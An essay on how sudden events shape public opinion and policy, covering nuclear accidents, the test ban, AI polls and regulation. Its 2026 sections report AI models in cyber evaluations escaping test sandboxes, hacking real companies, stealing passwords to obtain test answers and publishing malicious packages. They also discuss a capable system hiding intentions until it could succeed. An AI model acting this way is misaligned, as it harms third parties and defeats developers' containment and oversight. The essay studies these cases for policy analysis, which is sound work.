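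Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His definition requires an event to be sudden, relatively rare and harmful, and to become "known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously" (quoted in Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017, *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*). Officials who learn of an event no earlier than everyone else have little time to prepare a reassuring account.

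A sudden event is also more likely to change policy if an organised group already has a solution. The US Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on a comprehensive oil spill law when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. The proposals were mostly ready by then, and Congress passed a law 17 months later. When two well-organised sides offer opposite explanations of an accident, it may only give both of them more material for their arguments. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* says that focusing events have different effects at different times and in different fields, so the fact that one event changed policy is weak evidence that another will.

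### Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is a good test because pollsters have asked about it for decades and its three most famous accidents were all sudden. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, with no apparent damage to anyone's health. In Harris polls, Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point shortly afterwards. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that the lead recovered to 19 points by August, then disappeared for a time in the autumn, around the time an official commission reported on the accident. By January 1980 it was 12 points.

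People's views on safety moved much less. The share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" was only 2 points higher in the week after the accident than in the previous October. Americans could interpret the accident to suit their earlier opinions. Some were reassured because nobody was hurt and the emergency systems had worked, while others thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

People can also credit an accident with a change that came before it. Gallup links a sharp rise in opposition to nearby nuclear plants between 1976 and 1986 partly to Three Mile Island. But in October 1978, five months before the accident, Harris had already found that 56% of Americans opposed a plant in their community. When another pollster repeated the question shortly after the accident, the answers had hardly changed.

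People could know about the accident and take it seriously without turning against nuclear power. In France, 97% of people had heard of it, 76% considered it serious or catastrophic, and only 13% thought their own country was immune. Yet according to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*, French opposition to nuclear power had been falling since 1977 and, if anything, kept falling after the accident. Opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden and changed little in Japan and West Germany.

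### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 was far worse. *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) compiled polls from 11 countries and found that opposition to nuclear power rose in all of them, by about 30 points in Finland and Greece but only 12 in France and 6 in the United States. A year later, almost half of the increase remained.

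They then compared the change in each country with the average radiation dose people there would receive from the fallout. The correlation was 0.82 just after the accident and 0.79 a year later. Squaring the first figure gives 0.67, so differences in dose could account statistically for about two-thirds of the variation in how far opinion moved. Hardly anyone could measure the fallout for themselves, but publics reacted roughly in proportion to their exposure, which fits poorly with the idea of future shock. Hohenemser and Renn called the response surprisingly rational.

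People may have been reacting to government warnings rather than to the dose, though. Governments in several badly affected countries restricted milk or told people not to eat fresh vegetables, which could have frightened people whatever the dose. Even if the reaction was stronger in countries with higher doses, it could still have been too strong everywhere. In Poland, which received more fallout than almost anywhere outside the Soviet Union, the estimated extra risk of dying of cancer was at most 8 in 100,000, compared with about one in five from other causes.

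Hohenemser and Renn also offered an explanation for why part of the change lasted. After Three Mile Island, undecided people formed an opinion and tended to keep it, while many supporters wavered and then returned to their old view if the accident had not affected them. This fits Greece and Yugoslavia, where as many as 30% of people had been undecided before Chernobyl and opposition jumped afterwards. It fits Finland less well, because opposition rose about as much although few Finns had been undecided.

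The change lasted longer in the Netherlands. Good Authority's *Nuclear accidents and support for nuclear power* describes Dutch election surveys in which voters moved sharply against new plants after Chernobyl and stayed there for the next decade. Verplanken's *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989) found that people's estimates of the chance of a catastrophic accident kept rising until the end of 1987. Chernobyl had presumably left the front pages by then, so the public can stop paying attention to a danger and still think it more likely than before.

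Chernobyl's effect on American opinion is less clear. Rosa wrote in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001) that Three Mile Island made Americans ambivalent and Chernobyl then hardened them into opposition, with 60% against building more plants in 1999. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports an analysis by the same sociologist in which opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, much of it alongside the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and Chernobyl had little effect. Hohenemser and Renn found a small rise in American opposition after Chernobyl, which fits the second account better. Opinion can also change without an accident. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* (1999) reports an Associated Press poll in which support for nuclear power fell by 10 points between 1989 and 1999, to 45%.

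### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami hit the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Within a month, pollsters had interviewed people in 47 countries. Together Magazine reported that 57% had viewed nuclear power favourably before the accident and 49% did afterwards, while opposition had risen from 32% to 43%. But the "before" figures relied on people recalling, in the same interviews, what they used to think, and some may have remembered wrongly.

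Latré and colleagues used these interviews to study why countries differed. They found that support for nuclear power fell more in countries closer to Japan and in those building new reactors, where people were probably already debating it. Press freedom made no clear difference. An earlier team had used the same poll and found the opposite about distance, with support falling more in countries farther from Japan. If a change of statistical model can reverse the result, explanations of national differences deserve some caution.

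GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011), a survey of 23 countries, found that the Fukushima accident moved opinion most in Germany and had little effect in Britain or the United States. German newspapers often wrote about what Fukushima meant for their own country, and British papers did so less. Germany also had a strong antinuclear movement that had been making its case for decades. As Kingdon's account would suggest, the accident changed opinion most where it confirmed an existing worry.

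Elsewhere, some of the effect soon wore off. NS Energy reports that support across 24 countries rose from 38% in an Ipsos poll a month after the accident to 45% in the next one. In Britain, support returned to its previous level within the year, according to Carbon Brief's *Poll*.

| Accident | What pollsters measured | Before | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Lead of supporters of new plants, United States | 26 points | 1 point | 12 points after nine months |
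| Chernobyl, 1986 | Opposition, Yugoslavia | 42% | 78% | 66% after a year |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Opposition, United States | 43% | 49% | Still above 43% after a year |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Favourable view, 47 countries | 57%, from memory | 49% | Not measured in this poll |

An accident seems to change more minds, and for longer, when it affects people directly or when many people had no firm view beforehand. Many people may not have a firm view of AI. In June 2026, 37% of Americans told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they were equally concerned and excited about AI in daily life, though mixed feelings are different from indecision.

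### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which let ordinary people try a capable language model. The launch was sudden, but it falls outside Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it was not a disaster.

The launch of ChatGPT didn't immediately alarm the public. When Pew surveyed people in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after the launch, concern about AI in daily life was only a point higher than in 2021. It then rose by 14 points over the months before the 2023 survey. The launch may have started that rise, but the public warnings of 2023 could also have contributed.

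Fear of extinction fluctuated more. In 2023, 46% of 20,810 American adults told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In late 2024 the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. It rose again during 2025 (YouGov, 2025), well before the incidents of 2026. This pattern of alarm, decline and revival looks a good deal like Downs's cycle. Concern about AI in daily life did not decline in the same way, perhaps because people kept using chatbots after the warnings had left the news.

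### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, without the safeguards that normally block such attacks. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied its code packages, and from there reached a machine that was online. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and used stolen passwords and further flaws to get them.

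Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One of them published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour.

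More cases followed. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during its tests. Meta disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems. In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth case of its own, from January. On 9 October the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

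These incidents only partly fit the definition of a focusing event. They were sudden and did some harm, but officials and the public did not learn of them at the same time as the companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed early signals. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing, so the public would probably not have heard of those cases if Anthropic had not disclosed them. Nobody could have hidden Chernobyl for long, because the fallout set off alarms in Sweden.

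The companies also had the first chance to explain what had happened. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the setup was more at fault than the models' behaviour. In September it said this claim had been too strong. Its models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet they were using was real. When researchers edited the record to make that evidence clearer, the model that had published the malicious package still usually kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Someone who followed the news only in July would have missed the correction.

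### What the public noticed

The first incident made international news by the next day, when the German broadcaster DW published Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). Polls in the following months showed that Americans were wary of AI. In September, they wanted to slow its development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In October, 57% viewed AI negatively, with hacking and job losses among the risks they cited, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026).

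A high poll figure in October is weak evidence about the effect of an event in July unless the pollster asked the same question in June. The Existential Risk Observatory repeated its question and found that awareness rose from 24% in December 2025 to 34% by late August. It suggests that faster progress in AI and what it calls the "rogue AI summer" may explain the rise.

Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. If awareness had kept rising at the rate of the previous 20 months, it would have reached about 28% by August, leaving about 6 points that something new might explain. The standard error of that 6-point estimate is about 4.5 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 15 points, even if the samples had been random.

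Many Americans had also become more pessimistic about AI before July. The share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had become less positive after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. People who already distrusted AI may have been more likely to think of it when asked about extinction.

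Researchers would find it hard to separate the incidents' effect on public attention from the effect of AI progress. Models could break into other companies' systems only once they had become good enough at hacking, and the same progress produced better chatbots and more news about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked Americans twice in 2026 how much they had heard, read or seen about AI, but that question covers school homework and share prices as well as hacking. A count of news articles has the same problem unless it separates stories about the incidents from the rest.

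A Rutgers University survey offers a better way to measure the effect of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. It covered 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August, so 16 of its 28 days came before the disclosure. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 30% were angry about AI, up from 19% in late 2024. The researchers could estimate how much of that anger was new by comparing people who answered before 21 July with those who answered later. They would have to adjust the comparison, because late respondents often differ from early ones.

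The incidents probably raised awareness somewhat, but there is little sign that they made AI a political priority. When Americans voted in November, their main concerns were still the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. Three Mile Island may be the closest comparison. Nobody died in the AI incidents either, and people could see them as proof that the systems were out of control or as mistakes that the companies had found and were fixing.

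### Releasing AI in small steps

Companies could reduce future shock by releasing AI gradually. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made essentially this case in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in February 2023, though he did not use the term. He argued that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and introduce regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. He added that OpenAI would learn from how people used each model.

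Critics object that each release puts pressure on competitors. Google and Anthropic both released chatbots in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Anthropic had finished training its first Claude model the previous spring and, according to its *Core Views on AI Safety*, had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. Altman acknowledged in his essay that releases could speed up an unsafe race, and said OpenAI would change its plans if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits. Defenders can answer that Google was developing chatbots before ChatGPT existed. That suggests there would have been a race anyway, though perhaps a slower one.

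Gradual release may also make people too comfortable. If someone in 2022 had offered Denise, the bus driver, a program that read her messages and spent her money, she would probably have refused. But if she first uses a chatbot for recipes, then lets it draft her emails, then gives it her card details for the weekly shop, she may never feel she is making a large decision. Voters and legislators could get used to more capable systems in the same way.

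Getting used to something is reasonable if experience shows that it is safe, but a harmless AI model is weak evidence that a more capable successor will also be harmless. Concern about AI in Pew's surveys has stayed level since 2023, while models became far more capable. This could be because people were getting used to AI, or because they found the earlier models less harmful than they had feared.

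### Models that stay inside the companies

Gradual release can prepare people only for the models that companies release. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to make public.

In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

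Keeping models internal could undo much of what gradual release was meant to achieve. METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months implies a tenfold increase in a year. If public models stood still for a year while internal ones kept to the trend, people would be debating systems that could handle tasks of about 27 hours while the companies used systems that could handle tasks of about 270 hours. The public might then discover the difference all at once, through a theft, an accident or a competitor's release. In 1945, the Franck group feared that a similar surprise would destroy trust.

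The comparison with the atomic bomb has limits because AI development is less secret. Wartime censors kept even the subject of atomic energy out of the newspapers, while journalists write about unreleased AI models within weeks. AI companies compete with one another and want to impress customers and investors, which makes it harder for them to keep quiet about a breakthrough. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate its incidents, with wide access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information, whereas no outsider had comparable access to Los Alamos.

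The bomb's makers had a fairly good idea of what it would do, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Anthropic admitted that it later found more serious misbehaviour than its pre-release checks had led it to expect. So even if AI companies were fully open, the public would not learn everything it needed to know.

Companies could still publish test results for internal models and give outside evaluators access, which would reduce the surprise without the release of a dangerous system. But published test results are unlikely to inform as many people as ChatGPT's release did. Compton and Teller similarly argued that only using the atomic bomb would show the world what it was.

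### If the first serious accident is too large

Some people hope that a limited accident will persuade governments to act before a worse one happens. Nuclear power provides some support for this, since a mild accident preceded a much more serious one. But Birkland's 2006 book, as summarised in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, proposes that governments learn by accumulating experience over several disasters, which suggests that one may not be enough.

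Officials can also learn the wrong lesson from a sudden event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government concentrated on terrorism and paid less attention to natural hazards. The disaster response failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and Birkland found that this shift had weakened it more than flaws in the federal system had. Birkland (2009) therefore asks whether officials have learned anything and whether the lessons were the "correct" ones.

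People could easily draw the wrong lesson from one of the AI incidents. In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that its newest model had stopped attacking once it recognised that its target was real. When researchers later reran the model from points in the record of that incident, it kept attacking in most cases. They concluded that it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Learning from accidents also requires that people survive the first serious one and can still change course afterward. They could after every reactor accident. Those who fear losing control of AI think people might not be able to after an accident with an advanced system, because a system clever enough to defeat its makers would have a reason to wait until it could succeed. Weaker systems might still give a warning by trying too early. The Claude models in Anthropic's four incidents did not try to hide what they had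 done, but a more capable system might.

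## Whether public concern changes what governments and companies do

Even if a campaign or an accident makes people care more about advanced AI, governments and companies may not act differently as a result. Political scientists have studied for decades how far elected governments follow public opinion, and their results are less settled than either campaigners or cynics tend to assume.

### How much public opinion counts

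In the best-known study of this question, the political scientist Martin Gilens collected American polls on 1,779 possible policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether each became law within four years. He concluded that when income groups disagreed, policy was fairly responsive to the well-off and "virtually unrelated" to what people on low and middle incomes wanted. If the same is true of AI, persuading the average voter would have almost no effect on policy unless the well-off agreed.

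In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) traces this result to Gilens's method. Affluent and middle-income Americans agree about most policies (their support correlates at 0.94), which makes it hard to tell which group politicians are following. Gilens therefore looked only at policies where the groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns shows that this can hide real influence through Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each subset of the data disappears in the combined data.

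The invented figures below show how. They assume equal numbers of policies in each filled cell.

| Support among poorer people | Chance of becoming law, if the affluent like the policy more | Chance of becoming law, if poorer people like it more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | No such policies | 30% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 60% | No such policies | 30% | 30% |

Within each kind of policy, 20 points more support among poorer people raises the chance of a law by 10 points. But the policies that affluent people like more pass more often for some other reason, and poorer people like those policies less. So when all the policies are averaged together, poorer people's support seems to make no difference.

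Enns then analysed the views of the whole public alongside the positions of 43 interest groups. Public support and interest-group support predicted whether a policy became law about equally well. The data still can't show whether politicians listen equally to rich and poor, or how much influence billionaires have. Predicting a law also doesn't prove influence over it, since the same event may persuade voters and legislators separately.

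Other studies found less influence from public opinion. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), a review of articles in 68 journals, found that studies measuring both opinion and advocacy most often detected no influence from either. Better measurement might change that result, according to the review, and researchers have seldom asked whether the policies they study are typical.

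Public opinion seems to count for more when people care about the issue. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) concludes from a study of company takeover rules in Europe and Japan that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". When voters are watching, politicians have a reason to study a subject and resist lobbyists. According to American Affairs, Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a leading business lobby, took a position, and found that the chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The size of the majority may matter too. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, which covers seven health and immigration policies in American states, found that states were more likely to move a policy towards public opinion when the majority was large.

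Organised groups still drive much policy change. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports a count of 790 significant changes in American domestic policy since 1945. Historians credited interest groups more often than they credited public opinion, events, ideas or the media. They may find lobbying easier to trace than public mood because lobbyists leave letters and minutes, but the count is still a reason to doubt that public concern alone will produce a law.

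Large majorities agree on AI, but Jain's poll showed that the issue has low salience, which by Culpepper's account leaves companies much room to influence policy. Trippenbach and colleagues expect the technology lobby to get most of what it wants in Washington unless large numbers of people mobilise. They point to the industry's new super PACs, campaign funds that can spend without limit, and to the cryptocurrency lobby's earlier success with the same method.

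### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

In 1946, a campaign by atomic scientists could not bring about a treaty that needed Soviet consent. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. By then the public was worried about radioactive fallout from the tests, a more immediate danger than a future war.

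*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. One American test in the Pacific in 1954 was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radioactive fallout, and one of them died. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed anyone's health, but in 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was found in American wheat and milk. The body absorbs strontium-90 as if it were calcium, so a citizens' committee in St. Louis looked for it in children's baby teeth. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) describes the committee's work and credits it with helping to get the treaty ratified.

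Campaigners made good use of the danger to children. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, founded in 1957, ran an advertisement in which Benjamin Spock, the country's most famous baby doctor, looked anxiously at a little girl. According to *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984), 77% of Americans by late 1959 wanted to continue the temporary halt to nuclear testing that had begun the year before.

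Presidents noticed the public opposition to nuclear testing. In 1954 Eisenhower complained to his advisers that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and saw a halt to testing as a way to change that. When Kennedy announced the test ban agreement in July 1963, he spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones", which History News Network takes as a sign that the uproar over fallout had influenced him. The treaty addressed the public's main complaint by banning the tests that spread fallout, while still allowing underground tests.

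There is a good case against giving the public much of the credit for the test ban. Kennedy had supported a ban since 1956, and according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a Gallup poll in July 1961 found Americans in favour of testing by two to one. Opinion had changed greatly in eighteen months, probably because relations with Moscow had worsened. After signing the treaty, Kennedy had to persuade a fearful public to support it. One of his central motives was to stop more countries, above all China, from getting the bomb. There is also another explanation for the exemption of underground tests. They were the hardest to detect from abroad, and Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would not accept the inspections that Washington wanted.

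Khrushchev also decided the timing. The United States had proposed a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and he rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. American opinion cannot explain why he then changed his mind. His quarrel with China and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both leaders, are better explanations.

Public alarm probably helped put a test ban on the agenda and keep it there, so that an offer was ready when Khrushchev became willing to accept it. It also helped in the Senate, which approved the treaty 80 to 19 after years of campaigning by activists and a summer of lobbying by the White House. Public alarm therefore had some effect on policy, but it did not force the two governments to disarm.

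The treaty reduced the harm that people could see. Strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half within four years, although France and China never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere. Then Americans lost interest. Boyer reports that 64% named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1965. One student peace group, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, attracted only 25 in spring 1964 and disbanded. Both superpowers moved their tests underground and continued the arms race.

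The test ban gives mixed support to the advice to campaign on nearby harms. Fear for children's health motivated people and contributed to the treaty, but the treaty mostly solved the problem of fallout, and many people then stopped paying attention to the larger danger of nuclear war.

### What Americans want from AI rules

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of American voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute designed the survey itself and questioned 1,007 likely voters through opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. The full wording is in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

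The other much-quoted poll comes from the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause. The institute published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) on 19 October, three days before releasing its statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the poll between 29 September and 5 October. Verasight questioned 1,690 people in June 2026 for a third poll, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

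| Poll | What people responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" | Agree 86%, disagree 6% |
| AI Policy Institute | Government safety testing, after an argument for and an argument against | Support 59%, oppose 23% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
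| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or required safety measures | Ban 21%, safety measures 66% |
| Future of Life Institute | How people should develop superhuman AI | Never, or not until it is safe and controllable: 64% |
| Future of Life Institute | Slow, heavily regulated development | Support 73% |
| Verasight | Letting the federal government block the release of a risky system | Favour 80% |

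The off-switch statement is easy to agree with because it mentions no cost, objection or method. Another statement, which 84% of respondents agreed with, says that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it, so respondents could not support the demand without also accepting the premise. Support was lower for government testing, where the question included critics' arguments. However, the off-switch and testing questions concern different policies, and some voters who want an off switch may distrust the government with testing.

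The two questions about a ban described it in the same words but offered different alternatives. 63% of voters chose to ban more powerful AI when the alternative was no rules at all, but only 21% did when the alternative was required safety measures. Campaigners for and against a ban could each truthfully cite the figure that suits them. The institute interprets the larger figure as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition, which seems right.

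Before answering the Future of Life Institute's survey, people read a description of superhuman AI, which Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) prints in full. The description is even-handed in mentioning both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but it also includes the claim that many researchers expect a rapid transition from expert-level to superhuman systems, perhaps within weeks. People who had never considered the matter answered minutes after reading this. They could also support several approaches at once, and regulation like that for software was nearly as popular as the much stricter kind used for medicines.

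Bryson Gillette found that people who knew more about AI were warier of it. Among those who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% opposed superhuman AI or wanted proof of safety first, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the quiz gave credit for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who had absorbed the warnings about AI would score better, so the quiz itself creates part of the link between knowledge and wariness.

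Despite these weaknesses, three surveys with different wordings found large majorities for some kind of binding safety rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Republicans and Democrats differed by only two to six points on the main safety questions. The Future of Life Institute calls its findings a "clear mandate". A mandate usually means that voters chose a policy knowing the alternatives and will punish politicians who abandon it, but none of these polls tested whether voters would punish them.

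### Washington and Brussels

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. According to Transformer's overview of the bills, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, a power that four in five people favoured in Verasight's poll. The bills differ in what else they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would be slow to start.

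The proposals resemble what the public says it wants, but legislators could have got the same ideas from experts, company staff or the summer's hacking incidents. Congress often takes years to pass a bill, as it did with oil spills, so the absence of a law doesn't show that public concern has had no effect.

A regulator acted sooner by using an existing law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News. The commission had opened the investigation that summer under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models, so the investigation may affect a company's behaviour before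 any new statute does. It is unclear whether public concern prompted it. The commission can punish a company for misleading customers about safety, but it is poorly placed to decide whether a company should build a dangerous system that it describes honestly.

A single amendment to the European Union's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, loosened one set of rules and tightened another. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Many of those duties had been due to apply in August 2026. Since 2 December 2026, the amendment has also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

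The most likely cause of the ban was a scandal in January 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made sexualised pictures of real women and of children. People were outraged, and the EU agreed on a ban within months. Hardly anyone outside the industry and a few campaign groups was following the timetable for high-risk systems, and it was delayed. This roughly fits Culpepper's account, but the two measures also differ in other ways. The ban is short and few respectable companies wanted to defend fake nude pictures, whereas the high-risk duties are complicated and need technical standards that were late. The scandal also fits the lag claim, since the rule came after the harm.

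There is less evidence about how companies respond to public concern. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software, to a vetted group of organisations that would use it for defence. A company can take such a step regardless of public opinion, because its own engineers are worried or because it fears being blamed for an attack. To show that public opinion mattered, researchers would need to find company decisions that changed after opinion did, and rule out the other reasons.

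### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters acted against the AI industry. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Opponents of data centers talked mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). People might vote the same way on an aluminium smelter. A voter who uses a chatbot every day and doesn't fear superintelligence can still object to a noisy building that raises electricity prices. Building it two counties away would meet that objection without making the AI model any safer.

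The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that rules on AI matter to some of these voters. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety and security requirements. The alternative also included worker retraining, and many people pick a compromise when a pollster offers one, so the drop is hard to attribute to fear of advanced AI.

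The votes are better evidence of residents' power. Residents with a concrete local grievance and a binding ballot obstructed some of the world's richest companies without having to persuade Congress. If enough towns did the same, they might slow the growth of computing capacity, though few of the voters would have intended that.

### Should campaigners seek mass awareness?

Trippenbach and colleagues think that only public pressure can counter the industry's lobbying, and the Existential Risk Observatory and the Future of Life Institute also direct much of their work at the public. They argue that competing companies have little reason to slow down alone, and that politicians have little reason to make them unless voters care enough about the issue to vote on it. The best reply is that voters can only press their own government. Kennedy could not sign a test ban until Khrushchev agreed, and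 an American campaign cannot put pressure on a laboratory in China. The campaigners can answer that many of the leading companies are American, and that a government cannot negotiate an international slowdown that its own voters do not support.

Others start with officials and experts. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, briefs legislators individually, and by the end of 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which experts write for governments. Neither rejects public campaigning, and Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but this work needs a few hundred people to understand the subject well rather than millions to have heard of it. Historians tend to credit organised groups with policy changes, which supports this approach. But officials set aside the Franck Report, which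 well-informed insiders had written. Corporate lobbyists are also at their best in quiet persuasion, and they have more money to spend on it.

Another worry is that mass awareness could do harm, by polarising people or making them fatalistic. Those who fear polarisation usually cite Dan Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, but after more than three years of public warnings the parties remain close together on AI safety. They could still diverge if AI became a major election issue. The fear of fatalism goes back at least to 1959, when Leo Hoegh, who ran American civil defence, told the cabinet that *On the Beach*, a film about the last survivors of a nuclear war, was harmful because it produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness". The campaign for a nuclear test ban was thriving at the time, so not everyone can have felt hopeless.

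Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, warned in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023) that people who hear AI will be enormously powerful may conclude that their own side should build it first. Polling gives this some support. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% of voters chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage as their priority for AI policy, while 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards. Campaigners can reply that governments and companies were already racing, and had heard about AI's power from the people selling it.

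If campaigners predict a catastrophe within a few years and it does not come, people may ignore the next warning, even if it is better founded. Campaigners can reduce that risk by giving probabilities and avoiding dates, though this makes their message duller.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the warnings are wrong about the technology itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and institutions had to adapt. They expect people to keep control of AI much as they control other powerful tools, and fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would concentrate power in a few hands. The best reply is that OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers, and electricity has never done anything comparable. Narayanan and Kapoor could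 answer that ordinary security work can prevent a repeat. The main disagreement is over whether it can do so for much more capable systems.

People who expect AI to cause extinction and people who expect its effects to resemble the internet's agree on more of the immediate policy than their argument suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the second view, also favour incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and 69% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll supported a bill to protect AI company employees who report dangers.
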